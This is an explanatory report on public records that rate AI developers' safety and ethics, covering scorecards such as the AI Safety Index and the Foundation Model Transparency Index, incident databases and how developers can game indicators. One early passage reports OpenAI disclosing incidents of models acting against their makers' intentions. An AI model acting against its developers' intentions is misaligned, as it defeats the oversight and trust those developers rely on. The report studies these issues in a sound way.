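# Public databases of AI organisations' ethical performance: what to record, and how the measures can be gamed

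## What public records of AI developers exist and what they are for

Public records of AI developers are databases, indexes and registers that outsiders can use to learn how a developer builds, tests and releases its AI models. A developer is any organisation that builds and releases such models, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to small start-ups. Most people consult these records to find out whether a particular developer is careful. They can get a partial answer, and how complete it is depends on what information the compilers recorded and where they got it.

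Being careful here means ethical vigilance, which is how reliably a developer looks for harm its work may cause, acts on what it finds, and accepts the setbacks that result. A developer that runs every test but releases on schedule whatever the results has done only the easier part. Outsiders can rarely observe this vigilance, because developers decide in private whether to delay a release or drop a feature. Compilers of public records therefore mostly collect indirect evidence.

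Public records usually measure a developer's openness as a substitute for its ethical performance. But a developer can publish a great deal about a model it should never have released, and a secretive one may test thoroughly. Even the best-known scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), has this problem. (A scorecard turns records about several developers into grades, scores or ranks.) The index acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

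Good policies on paper are another substitute for good practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The scorers took the documents at face value, and they warn that a developer with strong internal practice but thin paperwork can score below one with weak practice and thorough paperwork. Developers also don't always keep their commitments. Elon Musk's company xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card (often called a system card), the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, limits and safeguards.

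An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. A developer may have few incidents on its record because its safeguards work, because it has few users, or because it rarely looks for them. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reported that OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents of misalignment, meaning that a model acted against its makers' intentions. If a database only counted incidents, a competitor that disclosed none that month would look better, and readers could not tell which of the two companies had searched for them.

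### Indicators and proxies

An indicator is one recorded item, such as whether outside testers had access to a model before release. Indicators come in four kinds, and all four can concern the same danger, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

- Policy: does the developer's safety framework commit it to test for this before release?
- Process: did its staff run a controlled trial of whether people with the model get further than people without it?
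- Disclosure: does the system card give the trial's results?
- Outcome: did outsiders who attacked the finished model's safeguards get through, or did anyone come to harm?

Policies and disclosures are easy to check because the document either exists or doesn't. Processes and outcomes are more closely related to vigilance but harder for outsiders to observe. Much of the evidence about processes also comes from the organisation being judged.

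Each of these items is a proxy, which people record because they cannot observe the thing they want to know about. How well a proxy captures the thing it is named after is called its construct validity, and this can be poor even when nobody has misbehaved. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both sets of figures are labelled as safety. The first covers only what developers commit to in their frameworks, where Meta's wording was more explicit, while broader scorecards also cover areas such as safety research and model cards. Neither figure is exactly wrong, but the scorers did not measure how careful Meta is.

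Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value once people gain by doing well on it. Suppose a scorecard awards a point for having a safety framework. All twelve developers in the study by Stelling and colleagues would get the same point, although the study's scores for their frameworks ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Nothing suggests that Cohere wrote its framework to earn a better score, but the point would give any developer without a framework a reason to publish the shortest one that qualifies. That would be gaming, which means raising a recorded figure without improving what it is meant to measure, and it can be done without making any false statements.

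### Four forms of record

A database of facts leaves the judging to the reader. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, for example, sets out which elements twelve developers' safety policies contain, without scoring the developers. It is published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Scorecards add a judgement about how much each fact matters. This saves readers a lot of work but requires them to trust someone else's weights. The distinction between a scorecard and a database isn't always clear. When Stein-Perlman relaunched AI Lab Watch in 2025, he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't feel great about the numbers and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. When a commenter asked why the site then had so many numbers, the reply was that they were much better than nothing. That is probably true, but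 publishing rough figures also leads to them being quoted in headlines.

Incident databases record events, while the other forms of public record cover developers or their documents. The editors of the AI Incident Database, for instance, collect alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part. An entry may include the names of the developer, a scammer who misused its product, or a police force that trusted the product too much. Working out who should have prevented the harm requires separate analysis.

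The last form is the statutory register, a list that the law obliges companies to join. These are routine in other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps registers of drug manufacturers and medical devices, and suppliers in the European Union must register any chemical they make or import above one tonne a year. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed something similar for the most capable AI models. Before release, a developer would file:

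- the model's size and a high-level description of its design
- the computing power and data that went into training it
- the results of the developer's own tests
- the security measures that protect the model from theft.

The developer would then confirm or correct its entry twice a year, and would pay a fine set as a percentage of its turnover if it failed to comply. The proposal is meant to give governments a basic view of what exists and who is responsible for it, and it involves no licence or minimum safety standard. McKernon and colleagues also want the register to be "pragmatically confidential", so it could be useful to a regulator but tell the public little.

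Legislators have so far concentrated on safety frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues describe two sets of rules. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, so public databases can use them directly. The law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Those that sign must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so the information goes to a regulator first.

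### The main records, and which are still alive

The broadest scorecard is the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes it about twice a year. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence the institute's staff had gathered on 37 indicators.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers only what the developers of large general-purpose models disclose. In the latest edition, from December 2025, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton score 13 companies on 100 indicators. The results show that companies with "open" models are not always more transparent, since DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download their models but scored in the bottom half.

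SaferAI, the non-profit behind the study by Stelling and colleagues, rates only safety frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria. According to the Future of Life Institute, it last updated its ratings in July 2026. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third of the twelve in the study, and the scorers disclose this. They also assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Readers may not notice that a score is out of date if the framework's version number isn't listed with it.

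AI Lab Watch has not changed since 15 September 2025. It is still useful for looking up what developers had done by then, but it is of little use for anything later.

The AI Incident Database is active and had reached Incident 1697 by September 2026. Members of the public submit cases and editors review them. Atherton (2026), one of the editors, warns in *AI Incident Roundup* against reading the entries as rates. The 148 entries that he and his colleagues added between May and July include a cluster from Kosovo, largely because he searched the local press there. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a second database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software compiles it from news reports, and in November 2026 it held about 18,900 incidents and hazards, roughly eleven times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. Differences in method and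 definition probably explain most of that gap, so counts from the two databases are not comparable.

Researchers at MIT use a language model to rate the severity of each incident in the AI Incident Database across 13 types of harm. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* cautions that some sampling bias is inevitable because people report incidents voluntarily. The same caution applies to all databases of this kind, so a lack of reported incidents at a developer is weak evidence that none occurred.

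The company reports under the G7's Hiroshima process are designed as self-reports. The G7, a group of large advanced economies, agreed a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and since February 2025 developers have been able to report how they follow it. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 reports from the first round. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires participants to attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge and to report again at least every 12 months. In May 2026 a revised version opened the scheme to smaller firms and to companies that only deploy AI, and the OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to take part. Organisations can now submit reports at any time, and those submitted by 1 September 2026 feed into the next review. The wider scope may well help adoption, but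 a growing share of the reports will come from organisations that build no models, so anyone comparing developers will have to filter those out.

Public records of AI developers fairly often stop being updated or go offline. *When Artificial Intelligence Fails* (Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago, 2023) examined four incident databases. One, the AI Incident Tracker, had apparently taken no new entries since June 2021. Another, Where in the World Is AI, had gone offline by the time the article appeared, along with its 415 cases. Anyone who plans to cite a public record over several years should keep copies.

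### Who uses the records, and for what

The information a database needs depends on who will act on it. People who build one without considering this tend to collect documents, because those are easy to find.

A regulator has to decide whether a developer has met a legal duty and whether to investigate or fine it. Under a law like SB 53, the decision depends on what the developer's framework required on the day of the conduct in question. The regulator therefore needs a dated, verbatim copy of every version of the framework and a dated account of what the developer did, and has almost no use for a summary or a grade.

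Customers, such as a bank that wants to build a service on someone else's model, must decide whether to buy and what safeguards to add, since they may inherit some of the liability if something goes wrong. They need facts about the model and version on offer. A grade for the whole developer can prompt useful questions to a supplier, but eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned business readers that the Index's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

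Investors decide whether to invest and at what price. Many already buy ESG ratings, which score a company's environmental, social and governance performance. For AI developers, they would want lawsuits, fines and serious incidents recorded in a form they can compare from year to year, so a compiler serving them must avoid redefining indicators with each edition, even when the new definitions are better.

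Someone with a job offer wants to know whether to take it, and whether they could object to something once inside. Published policy alone can mislead them, so they also need to know how the company acts. For example, the Future of Life Institute judged the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticising the company. Public evaluation also offers some leverage, since Stelling and colleagues cite research that companies often respond to it when their reputation affects whom they can hire.

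Journalists use a public record to decide which stories to pursue, so they need the primary documents more than anyone's interpretation of them. They also supply information for the record. The Future of Life Institute credits investigative reporting with revealing practices that developers had not disclosed, which is a reason to make it easy for reporters to submit corrections and new material.

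Developers also use these records, and their needs conflict with those of other users. Rodrigues and colleagues found that incident databases are primarily for AI developers and managers, so that engineers can learn from other people's failures. An entry must therefore describe the technical cause in some detail, and the people who know the cause usually work for the developer whose system failed. They will presumably share less if the entry lowers their employer's grade. Anyone who wants one database to serve both engineers and regulators has to decide early whether a near miss counts against the developer that reports it.

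## Choosing what to record

A public database could record hundreds of facts about an AI developer, but most would reveal little about its vigilance. The facts that are easiest to collect also tend to be the easiest to manufacture. Four tests help to decide which facts to record.

1. Does the indicator track vigilance? It should change when a developer becomes more or less careful, and stay the same when only the paperwork changes.
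2. Can an outsider observe it? If only the developer knows the answer, the entry is a self-report, and readers depend on the word of the organisation they are judging.
3. What would it cost to fake? Signing a pledge costs nothing, whereas letting outside testers publish bad news can be expensive for a developer with a bad model.
4. Could a careful developer score badly on it? If so, the indicator may punish the behaviour it should encourage.

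Few indicators pass all four, because the facts that track vigilance best are mostly visible only from inside.

The AI Pluralism Index, presented in *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2026), credits a practice only if it is recorded in a public, dated document and affects who makes a decision, the process they must follow or the outcome. A press release without details earns no credit, and neither does an advisory body with no published remit or membership. But a developer can also do good work in private and get no credit for it, so a database needs to keep "unknown" separate from "no". Mushkani does not penalise developers for incidents they disclose, and gives them credit if they publish an analysis of what went wrong. This protects developers who find more problems because they look harder.

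### Twelve candidates

The ratings below are judgements, and someone compiling a database for different readers could reasonably change several of them.

| Candidate indicator | Does it track vigilance? | Can outsiders observe it? | Cost to fake | Could a careful developer score badly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between testing and release | Partly: staff need time to act on results | Seldom, unless the developer dates its tests | Low: test an early version, then wait | Yes, if it tests throughout training |
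| Outside testers' access and freedom to publish | Strongly | Partly, from system cards and the testers themselves | High, if testers can publish bad news | Yes, if it is small and testers are busy |
| System card published with the model | Weakly | Yes | Low: a thin card qualifies | Seldom |
| Share of staff or computing power spent on safety | Partly | No | Low: relabel existing work | Yes, if every team does some safety work |
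| Whistleblower policy | Weakly | Yes, if it is public | Low | Yes, if it keeps a good policy internal |
| Treatment of past whistleblowers | Strongly | Only when a case reaches the press or a court | High | Yes, if an accusation is false |
| Lobbying compared with stated positions | Partly | Testimony yes, private meetings no | Moderate: a trade association can object instead | Yes, if a bill is badly drafted |
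| Military use and its limits | Partly: limits and monitoring matter most | Partly, because of secrecy | Moderate | Yes, in the eyes of readers who oppose all military work |
| User privacy | Partly: it shows care for users | Yes, from the terms of service | High: stricter defaults mean less training data | Seldom |
| Pay and conditions of data workers | Partly: it shows care for people with little power | Rarely, where contractors employ them | Low: quote a flattering average | Yes, if a contractor misleads it |
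| Safety benchmark scores | Partly | Yes | Moderate: train the model for the test | Yes, if its customers add the safeguards |
| Anonymous staff survey | Strongly, if staff answer freely | Only with the developer's consent | Moderate: managers can press staff | Yes, if its staff are unusually frank |

Outside testing is worth recording, but a field that only says "yes" would be of little use. The Future of Life Institute asks developers about their financial and commercial ties to each outside evaluator. It found that OpenAI was the only one of the nine to disclose how outside tests relate to use inside the company, and that OpenAI's outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. A useful entry would name the tester, the model version, the dates of access, who paid and who could block publication. The dates would also give a compiler most of the information needed to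 calculate the time between testing and release.

Spending shares can seem more rigorous than they are because they are numbers. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over four years. Many people took this to mean a fifth of its total computing power, but a fixed amount becomes a small share if the total grows quickly. If a database records such figures at all, it should quote the exact wording and state what total the percentage refers to.

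On privacy, the Future of Life Institute found that all nine developers train on at least some users' conversations by default, so a yes-or-no field would have the same answer for all of them. A record of changes over time is more informative. Anthropic, for example, asked consumer users to opt in until August 2025, when it started using their conversations unless they opted out.

None of the index's 37 indicators covers the pay or conditions of the data workers who label training material and review harmful content. This information is hard to get, but a field for it would at least let readers see which developers have disclosed nothing.

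### Whistleblowing, lobbying and military work

A whistleblower policy is easy to write, so the Future of Life Institute assesses the policy and the company's behaviour separately. It rates each policy on 29 criteria, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the policy covers breaches of the safety framework. Anthropic averages 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. The institute found no evidence that any of the nine developers it assessed monitors for retaliation in the year after an investigation or has outsiders certify its reporting system.

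Behaviour can look quite different. A former Meta director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, faces a $50,000 penalty each time she breaks an arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting her memoir about the company. The Future of Life Institute found no reported cases of this kind at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and its reviewers disagreed about whether that deserved any credit. Large companies also attract accusations that fail. A London employment tribunal dismissed a Google sales employee's claim, unrelated to AI safety, that the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager. An entry should therefore state what stage a case has reached and whether it concerns AI safety.

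Lobbying is a useful check on public statements because it costs money and often leaves a trail, but it is hard to decide whose lobbying counts as a company's own. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill, in 2026. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had meanwhile helped to found Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against "burdensome regulation" and has raised more than $125 million. OpenAI's head of global affairs says the company does not directly fund any such group. Google and Meta belong to a trade association that opposed the Illinois bill.

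A database should record a company's actions separately from those of its executives and trade associations, so that readers can decide how much to attribute to the company. It should also record which part of a bill was in dispute. A single "for" or "against" would misdescribe Anthropic's response to SB 1047, an earlier California bill, because the company raised concerns about key provisions and its chief executive later gave the bill cautious support.

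Readers judge military work differently depending on their values, so they need the details. The Future of Life Institute gives a dated list of each developer's contracts and policy changes, and warns that some items rest on contested press reports. Anthropic's list shows why one field isn't enough. In July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 it refused to allow all lawful military uses of its models, insisting on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply chain risk and ordered commanders to remove its products, and keeping to a stated limit despite such consequences is evidence of vigilance.

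The same list includes press reports that Anthropic's model may have played a part in targeting a school in Minab, Iran, in a strike that killed at least 175 people. Asked about this, the company's chief executive conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. A developer that can't see how a customer uses its model will struggle to look for harm from that use, whatever the contract forbids. Military entries should therefore record what monitoring the developer has, as well as what it prohibits.

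### The AI Safety Index as a worked case

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on major safety incidents and on military use. The Future of Life Institute sorts them into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers tests that developers have carried out on their current models, so that promises to test don't count.
- Current harms (9) is meant to capture results. It combines four sets of benchmarks with indicators on safeguards, watermarks, privacy, incidents and military use.
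- Safety frameworks (4) asks whether a developer's written policy identifies risks, sets measurable limits, provides safeguards and makes someone responsible.
- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute included it because it considers planning for existential risk a pressing need.
- Governance and accountability (4) looks at whether anything inside the company could hold its managers to their word.
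- Information sharing (10) covers openness about products and risks, voluntary commitments, and lobbying.

The number of indicators in a domain is a poor measure of how broadly they cover it. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and half of those on information sharing record whether a developer signed or submitted something. Signing takes little effort, and signatures are common in the index partly because they are easy to verify.

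The Future of Life Institute admits that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture. It also admits that it cannot assess what developers spend on protecting their model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model. It instead looks at how developers assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. But a developer could test thoroughly whether its model helps hackers and still guard its own weights poorly, and outsiders tend to learn about weak security after a breach.

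The third gap is harm that benchmarks don't measure. The institute lists psychosis and self-harm associated with AI, damage to education, concentration of power and environmental costs, and it advises readers to treat benchmark performance as a floor. Its figures support this advice. Alibaba's model had the highest average score on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, 0.98 out of 1, but Alibaba Cloud has published no safety framework. A model's ability to refuse harmful requests is worth recording, but it doesn't show how the company would respond to a worrying test result.

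### Two indicators that may measure agreement

Two of the indicators on information sharing involve the publisher itself. One is whether a developer answered the institute's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

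The Future of Life Institute organised that statement. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release on the institute's website, announces that the institute launched it, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the institute as organiser. The computer scientist Stuart Russell signed the statement and is on the panel that grades the developers. The index's definition of the indicator describes an open letter with a broad coalition behind it and leaves out the institute's role, although a later page calls the letter the institute's statement.

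Endorsement is easy to observe but does badly on the other tests. Signing takes little effort, and of the nine chief executives, only Z.ai's signed, though Z.ai has published no safety framework. A careful developer might refuse to sign because it thinks a ban would be unenforceable or would favour less careful rivals. The Future of Life Institute also reports that six current employees at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI signed, but their individual views reveal little about how their employers behave.

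Answering the survey is better evidence, because the questions cover matters that developers rarely disclose and critics can examine the answers. But a developer that answers gains twice, since the Future of Life Institute also uses the answers as evidence for other indicators. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblower policy, but its survey answers helped it score slightly higher on policy quality than OpenAI, which publishes one.

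A developer might also ignore the survey because it distrusts the people who sent it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes prominent researchers who share its concerns. These facts don't make the grades wrong, but a database meant to be useful to people who disagree with its publisher could broaden both indicators. It could record which outside questionnaires a developer has answered, whoever sent them, and list its leaders' public positions on AI policy without scoring them.

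### Mistral's objection

The French developer Mistral came last in the index. eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* reported the company's objection that the institute's framework does not suit how it builds models. Mistral releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It told Axios that this lets businesses build in the safety controls their own situation requires. It added that a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is also a risk, and that open models are the check on that risk.

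This is partly right. Outsiders can study an open-weight model without asking permission, and the index gives little credit for that. Its benchmarks test models without any controls a business customer would add. One indicator measures whether developers stop people from removing safeguards through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, and anyone who releases weights will almost inevitably score badly on it. The index also has no indicator for concentration of power, which Mistral says its approach guards against.

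Openness makes checks before release more important. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* points out that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, and that users can remove the safeguards with minimal effort. Thousands of stripped versions are already in circulation, and controls added by responsible businesses do not stop other users from removing the safeguards. The developer of a closed model can correct some mistakes after release, whereas Mistral has to find them beforehand.

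Many of Mistral's poor results are also unrelated to open weights. It signed the safety commitments announced at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, which include publishing a safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute found that it had not published one. The institute also found no public whistleblower policy and no detailed description of how Mistral's model should behave. Mistral could publish all three and keep its weights open. Z.ai also releases the weights of its best model, and it finished four places higher. Open weights count in a developer's favour on user privacy, because customers can run the model on their own machines. Mistral's openness is not exceptional either, since the European Open Source AI Index judged in December 2025 that the Mistral 3 family "fails to set a new standard for openness".

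People still disagree about what counts as ethical. Mushkani measures pluralism, which he defines as how far the people affected by AI can shape its goals, data, safeguards and use. In his pilot, OpenAI came first with 0.32 out of 1 and Anthropic second with 0.20, while Mistral and Google DeepMind were roughly level at between 0.15 and 0.17. He had evidence for only about 15% to 40% of the indicators, depending on the organisation, so small differences mean little. But a different idea of ethics can produce a different order. Compilers can't avoid choosing one, so they should state their choice and word the facts neutrally. For example, they should record "weights available to download" rather than "fails to protect safeguards", so that both sides of the argument about open models can use the entry.

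### Can staff surveys measure safety culture?

Safety culture is, roughly, how people in an organisation treat safety when it conflicts with something else they want. SKYbrary's aviation reference page *Safety Culture* explains that written procedures aren't enough, because air traffic staff may not follow them if they believe the real priority is to keep traffic moving. They pick up that belief from colleagues and especially from their superiors. At an AI developer, the competing priority might be meeting a launch date.

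Scoring the documents cannot reveal this. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50% for risk culture and credited its framework for mentioning employee surveys, but the framework describes a survey of what staff expect from future AI progress. They also gave xAI 75% for a culture of speaking up, based on its promises to protect whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute, which looked for detailed provisions, gave xAI's whistleblower policy 1.0 out of 10. Both scores are for written promises, and neither shows whether an engineer at xAI would feel safe raising a concern.

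Other hazardous industries survey their staff about safety. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, uses a questionnaire of about 55 questions on up to 11 topics, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The topics include management's commitment to safety, reporting and the handling of risk, and staff answer on a five-point scale from strongly agree to strongly disagree. Staff are anonymous but give their role, so analysts can compare managers' answers with controllers'. At an AI developer, a large gap between the answers of safety researchers and senior managers would be worth knowing about.

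*When technology is not enough* (2025) describes a similar exercise on cybersecurity at a safety-critical industrial organisation. The researchers asked staff 62 questions about what they knew, thought and did, and also held interviews. Surveys like these can measure how staff perceive safety, but they can't show that those perceptions are accurate, because people may feel confident about a danger that nobody has investigated.

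AI developers could run such surveys without much difficulty. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes regularly surveying AI researchers about how they use AI and how much time it saves them, and comparing safety teams with others. The same questionnaire could include questions about culture.

Publishing the results of a staff survey is harder than running one. The researchers in *When technology is not enough* promised staff that their answers would be anonymous and would not be used to evaluate them or their units. A scorecard that uses survey results evaluates the employer, so staff who own its shares or like working there have a reason to answer generously. The Future of Life Institute recommends an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, though it reports no such survey at any of the nine developers. If the 70% threshold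 affected grades, managers would have a reason to coach staff to give the answers needed to reach it.

A database could instead record whether an independent body ran a survey, what it asked, how many staff replied and what the company changed afterwards. The detailed results could stay with the company and perhaps its regulator. Readers would lose some information, but staff would have less reason to slant their answers.

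### An entry for one model

Mistral Large 3 suits an entry without a grade because people who disagree about open models should be able to accept the same facts about it. The entry's dates show when something happened or when someone last checked it.

| Field | Recorded fact | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mistral Large 3, listed as 675B, part of the Mistral 3 family | Notice of 2 December 2025 | European Open Source AI Index |
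| Weights | Available in full, with no tamper-resistant safeguards | Checked to 3 June 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| Safety framework | None published, although Mistral signed the Seoul commitments | Checked to 3 June 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| Controlled trial of whether the model helps people cause harm | None found | Checked to 3 June 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Not public | Checked to 3 June 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
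| Training on users' data | On by default, except for enterprise accounts and paid access for software developers | 2026 terms | Mistral, cited by Future of Life Institute |
| HELM Safety | 0.67 out of 1; higher is safer | Retrieved 31 May 2026 | Stanford, cited by Future of Life Institute |
| AIR-Bench | 0.40 out of 1; higher is safer | Retrieved 31 May 2026 | Stanford, cited by Future of Life Institute |
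| Center for AI Safety benchmarks | 69.27; lower is safer | Retrieved 15 May 2026 | Center for AI Safety, cited by Future of Life Institute |
| Whistleblower policy (whole company) | Mistral says it has one; no public text found | Checked to 3 June 2026 | Future of Life Institute |
| Security breach (whole company) | Mistral confirmed a breach and said core systems and user data were unaffected | May 2026 | Mistral, cited by Future of Life Institute |

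"None found" means someone looked, and it leaves room for a correction. The entry marks facts that apply to the whole company, so that readers don't mistake the security breach for a fault in this model. Where Mistral is the only source for a claim, the entry attributes it to Mistral.

Database maintainers should check benchmark figures before copying them. The Future of Life Institute lists a score of 0.00 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the social bias test, one of the five HELM Safety tests. The model's listed average of 0.87 covers only the other four. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70, close to Mistral's 0.67. The zero probably stands for a missing result, and maintainers should mark it as missing.

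Scores can also confuse readers when it is unclear whether higher or lower is better. One Center for AI Safety benchmark covers dangerous virology questions, and the Future of Life Institute defines the score as the rate at which a model refuses to answer. Mistral Large 3's score of 100 would be perfect by that definition, but in the overall average, lower figures count as safer and 100 is the worst possible result. The model therefore presumably refused none of the questions.

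## Recording what companies disclose and which promises they keep

The entry for Mistral Large 3 contains disclosures (things a developer has told the public) and one promise, to publish a safety framework. The database's compilers can check a disclosure on the day it appears, but they have to follow a promise for years, and the developer may reword it in the meantime.

### Scoring a disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is probably the most detailed attempt to score what AI companies disclose. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies' flagship models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and how the company releases it, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who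 uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

Each indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on what earns the point and an example of a good enough answer. The table shows the indicator "Model theft prevention measures", with IBM's answer from Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Definition | Whether the developer discloses the security measures that stop people from copying or releasing the model's weights without permission |
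| Scoring rule | One point for describing specific steps to protect the weights, or for stating that there are none |
| Example of a sufficient disclosure | The developer keeps the weights on encrypted storage with hardware-based keys, monitors queries for attempts to reconstruct them, and audits staff access logs every month |
| IBM's answer | Access controls during training and storage; after release, anyone can download the weights |
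| Score | 1 |

IBM gets the point although it gives its weights away, because the indicator is about whether readers can find out what a developer does.

Answers need to be specific to earn points. On how companies acquire training data, the scoring rule lists seven methods and requires the developer to identify the ones it uses. IBM earned the point by naming four methods: using existing public datasets, crawling the web, licensing data and generating it with other models. OpenAI did not earn it. Its answer in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* is a sentence from its system card, which mentions public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users and human trainers. This wording was presumably too vague, since it doesn't specify, for example, whether the company crawls the web itself or uses datasets that others have collected.

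A few words in a scoring rule can also decide a point. IBM gave the same answer to two neighbouring indicators about its safeguards. It said it doesn't measure risk before adding them because the unfinished model isn't suitable for the tests. IBM got the point for disclosing how well its safeguards work, because that rule exempts developers that do not reduce risk "in this way", but it got no point for letting outsiders reproduce the results, because that rule exempts only developers that do not reduce risk at all. Anyone who writes indicators should expect to spend a lot of time on exceptions. Stanford CRFM publishes the rule, the company's answer and the reason for each score, so readers can at least see how it reached each decision.

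### Who supplied the answers

The researchers asked 23 companies for a report covering all 100 indicators. Seven agreed, or 30%, down from 74% in 2024, according to Stanford CRFM. The researchers compiled reports on six more companies from public documents to keep important developers such as Anthropic and DeepSeek in the index. The other ten, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, have no score, and one of them said its team was too busy.

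Two researchers scored every answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their draft scores and could correct or add to the answers, which raised scores by 9.7 points on average and by 19 for AI21 Labs.

| Company | Score out of 100 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Company |
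| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | Researchers |

The average score is 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers also changed 91 of the 100 indicators. Database maintainers should copy figures from the full list of scores, because the text of the paper isn't always consistent. For example, one passage gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.

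Companies that wrote their own reports average 54, and the others average 25. Part of this gap reflects effort spent on the index. A company that writes its own report can disclose things outsiders could not have found, such as an organisation chart. For 59% of the indicators on what goes into a model, only companies that wrote their own reports scored.

But companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on public material, such as downloadable weights or terms of use, so whether a company wrote its own report should make little difference. Companies that did averaged 4.6 out of 6, against 3.5 for the rest. This gap is much smaller than the one in the overall scores, but it still exists, so both explanations are probably partly right. Writing a report doesn't guarantee a higher score either. Meta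 wrote its own and scored 31, while Anthropic scored 46 without writing one, although its staff discussed the draft with the researchers at length.

A database that mixes the two kinds of report should therefore show who wrote each answer. Otherwise readers may mistake a company's willingness to fill in a form for openness towards the public.

### What a high score means

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history, but it measures only how much the company has disclosed. A company earns the same point for disclosing a poor practice as for disclosing a good one.

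Risk thresholds, for example, are test results that would lead a developer to delay or cancel a release. A developer can earn the point by explaining its thresholds or by disclosing that it has none. A company with no threshold can therefore earn the same point as IBM, which holds back any model that averages below 0.8 on AttaQ, a test published by IBM's own researchers that covers harms such as violence, deception and leaks of personal data.

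The indicator on outside testing before release works similarly. In the researchers' example of a good answer, METR tests the model and controls whether the results are published. IBM's arrangement is weaker. It pays two security firms to attack some of its models and report back to it. It also gives early access to two organisations that run public leaderboards, and can decide against publication after seeing their results. IBM disclosed all this and got the point, so readers have to check the answer itself to learn whether testers can publish bad results.

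Scoring companies only on disclosure gives them no reason to hide a weak practice. To stop readers from mistaking openness for good conduct, a database can record both whether the company disclosed each practice and what the practice is. Readers can then count the disclosures to measure openness or read the practices to judge conduct.

### Scoring promises to the White House

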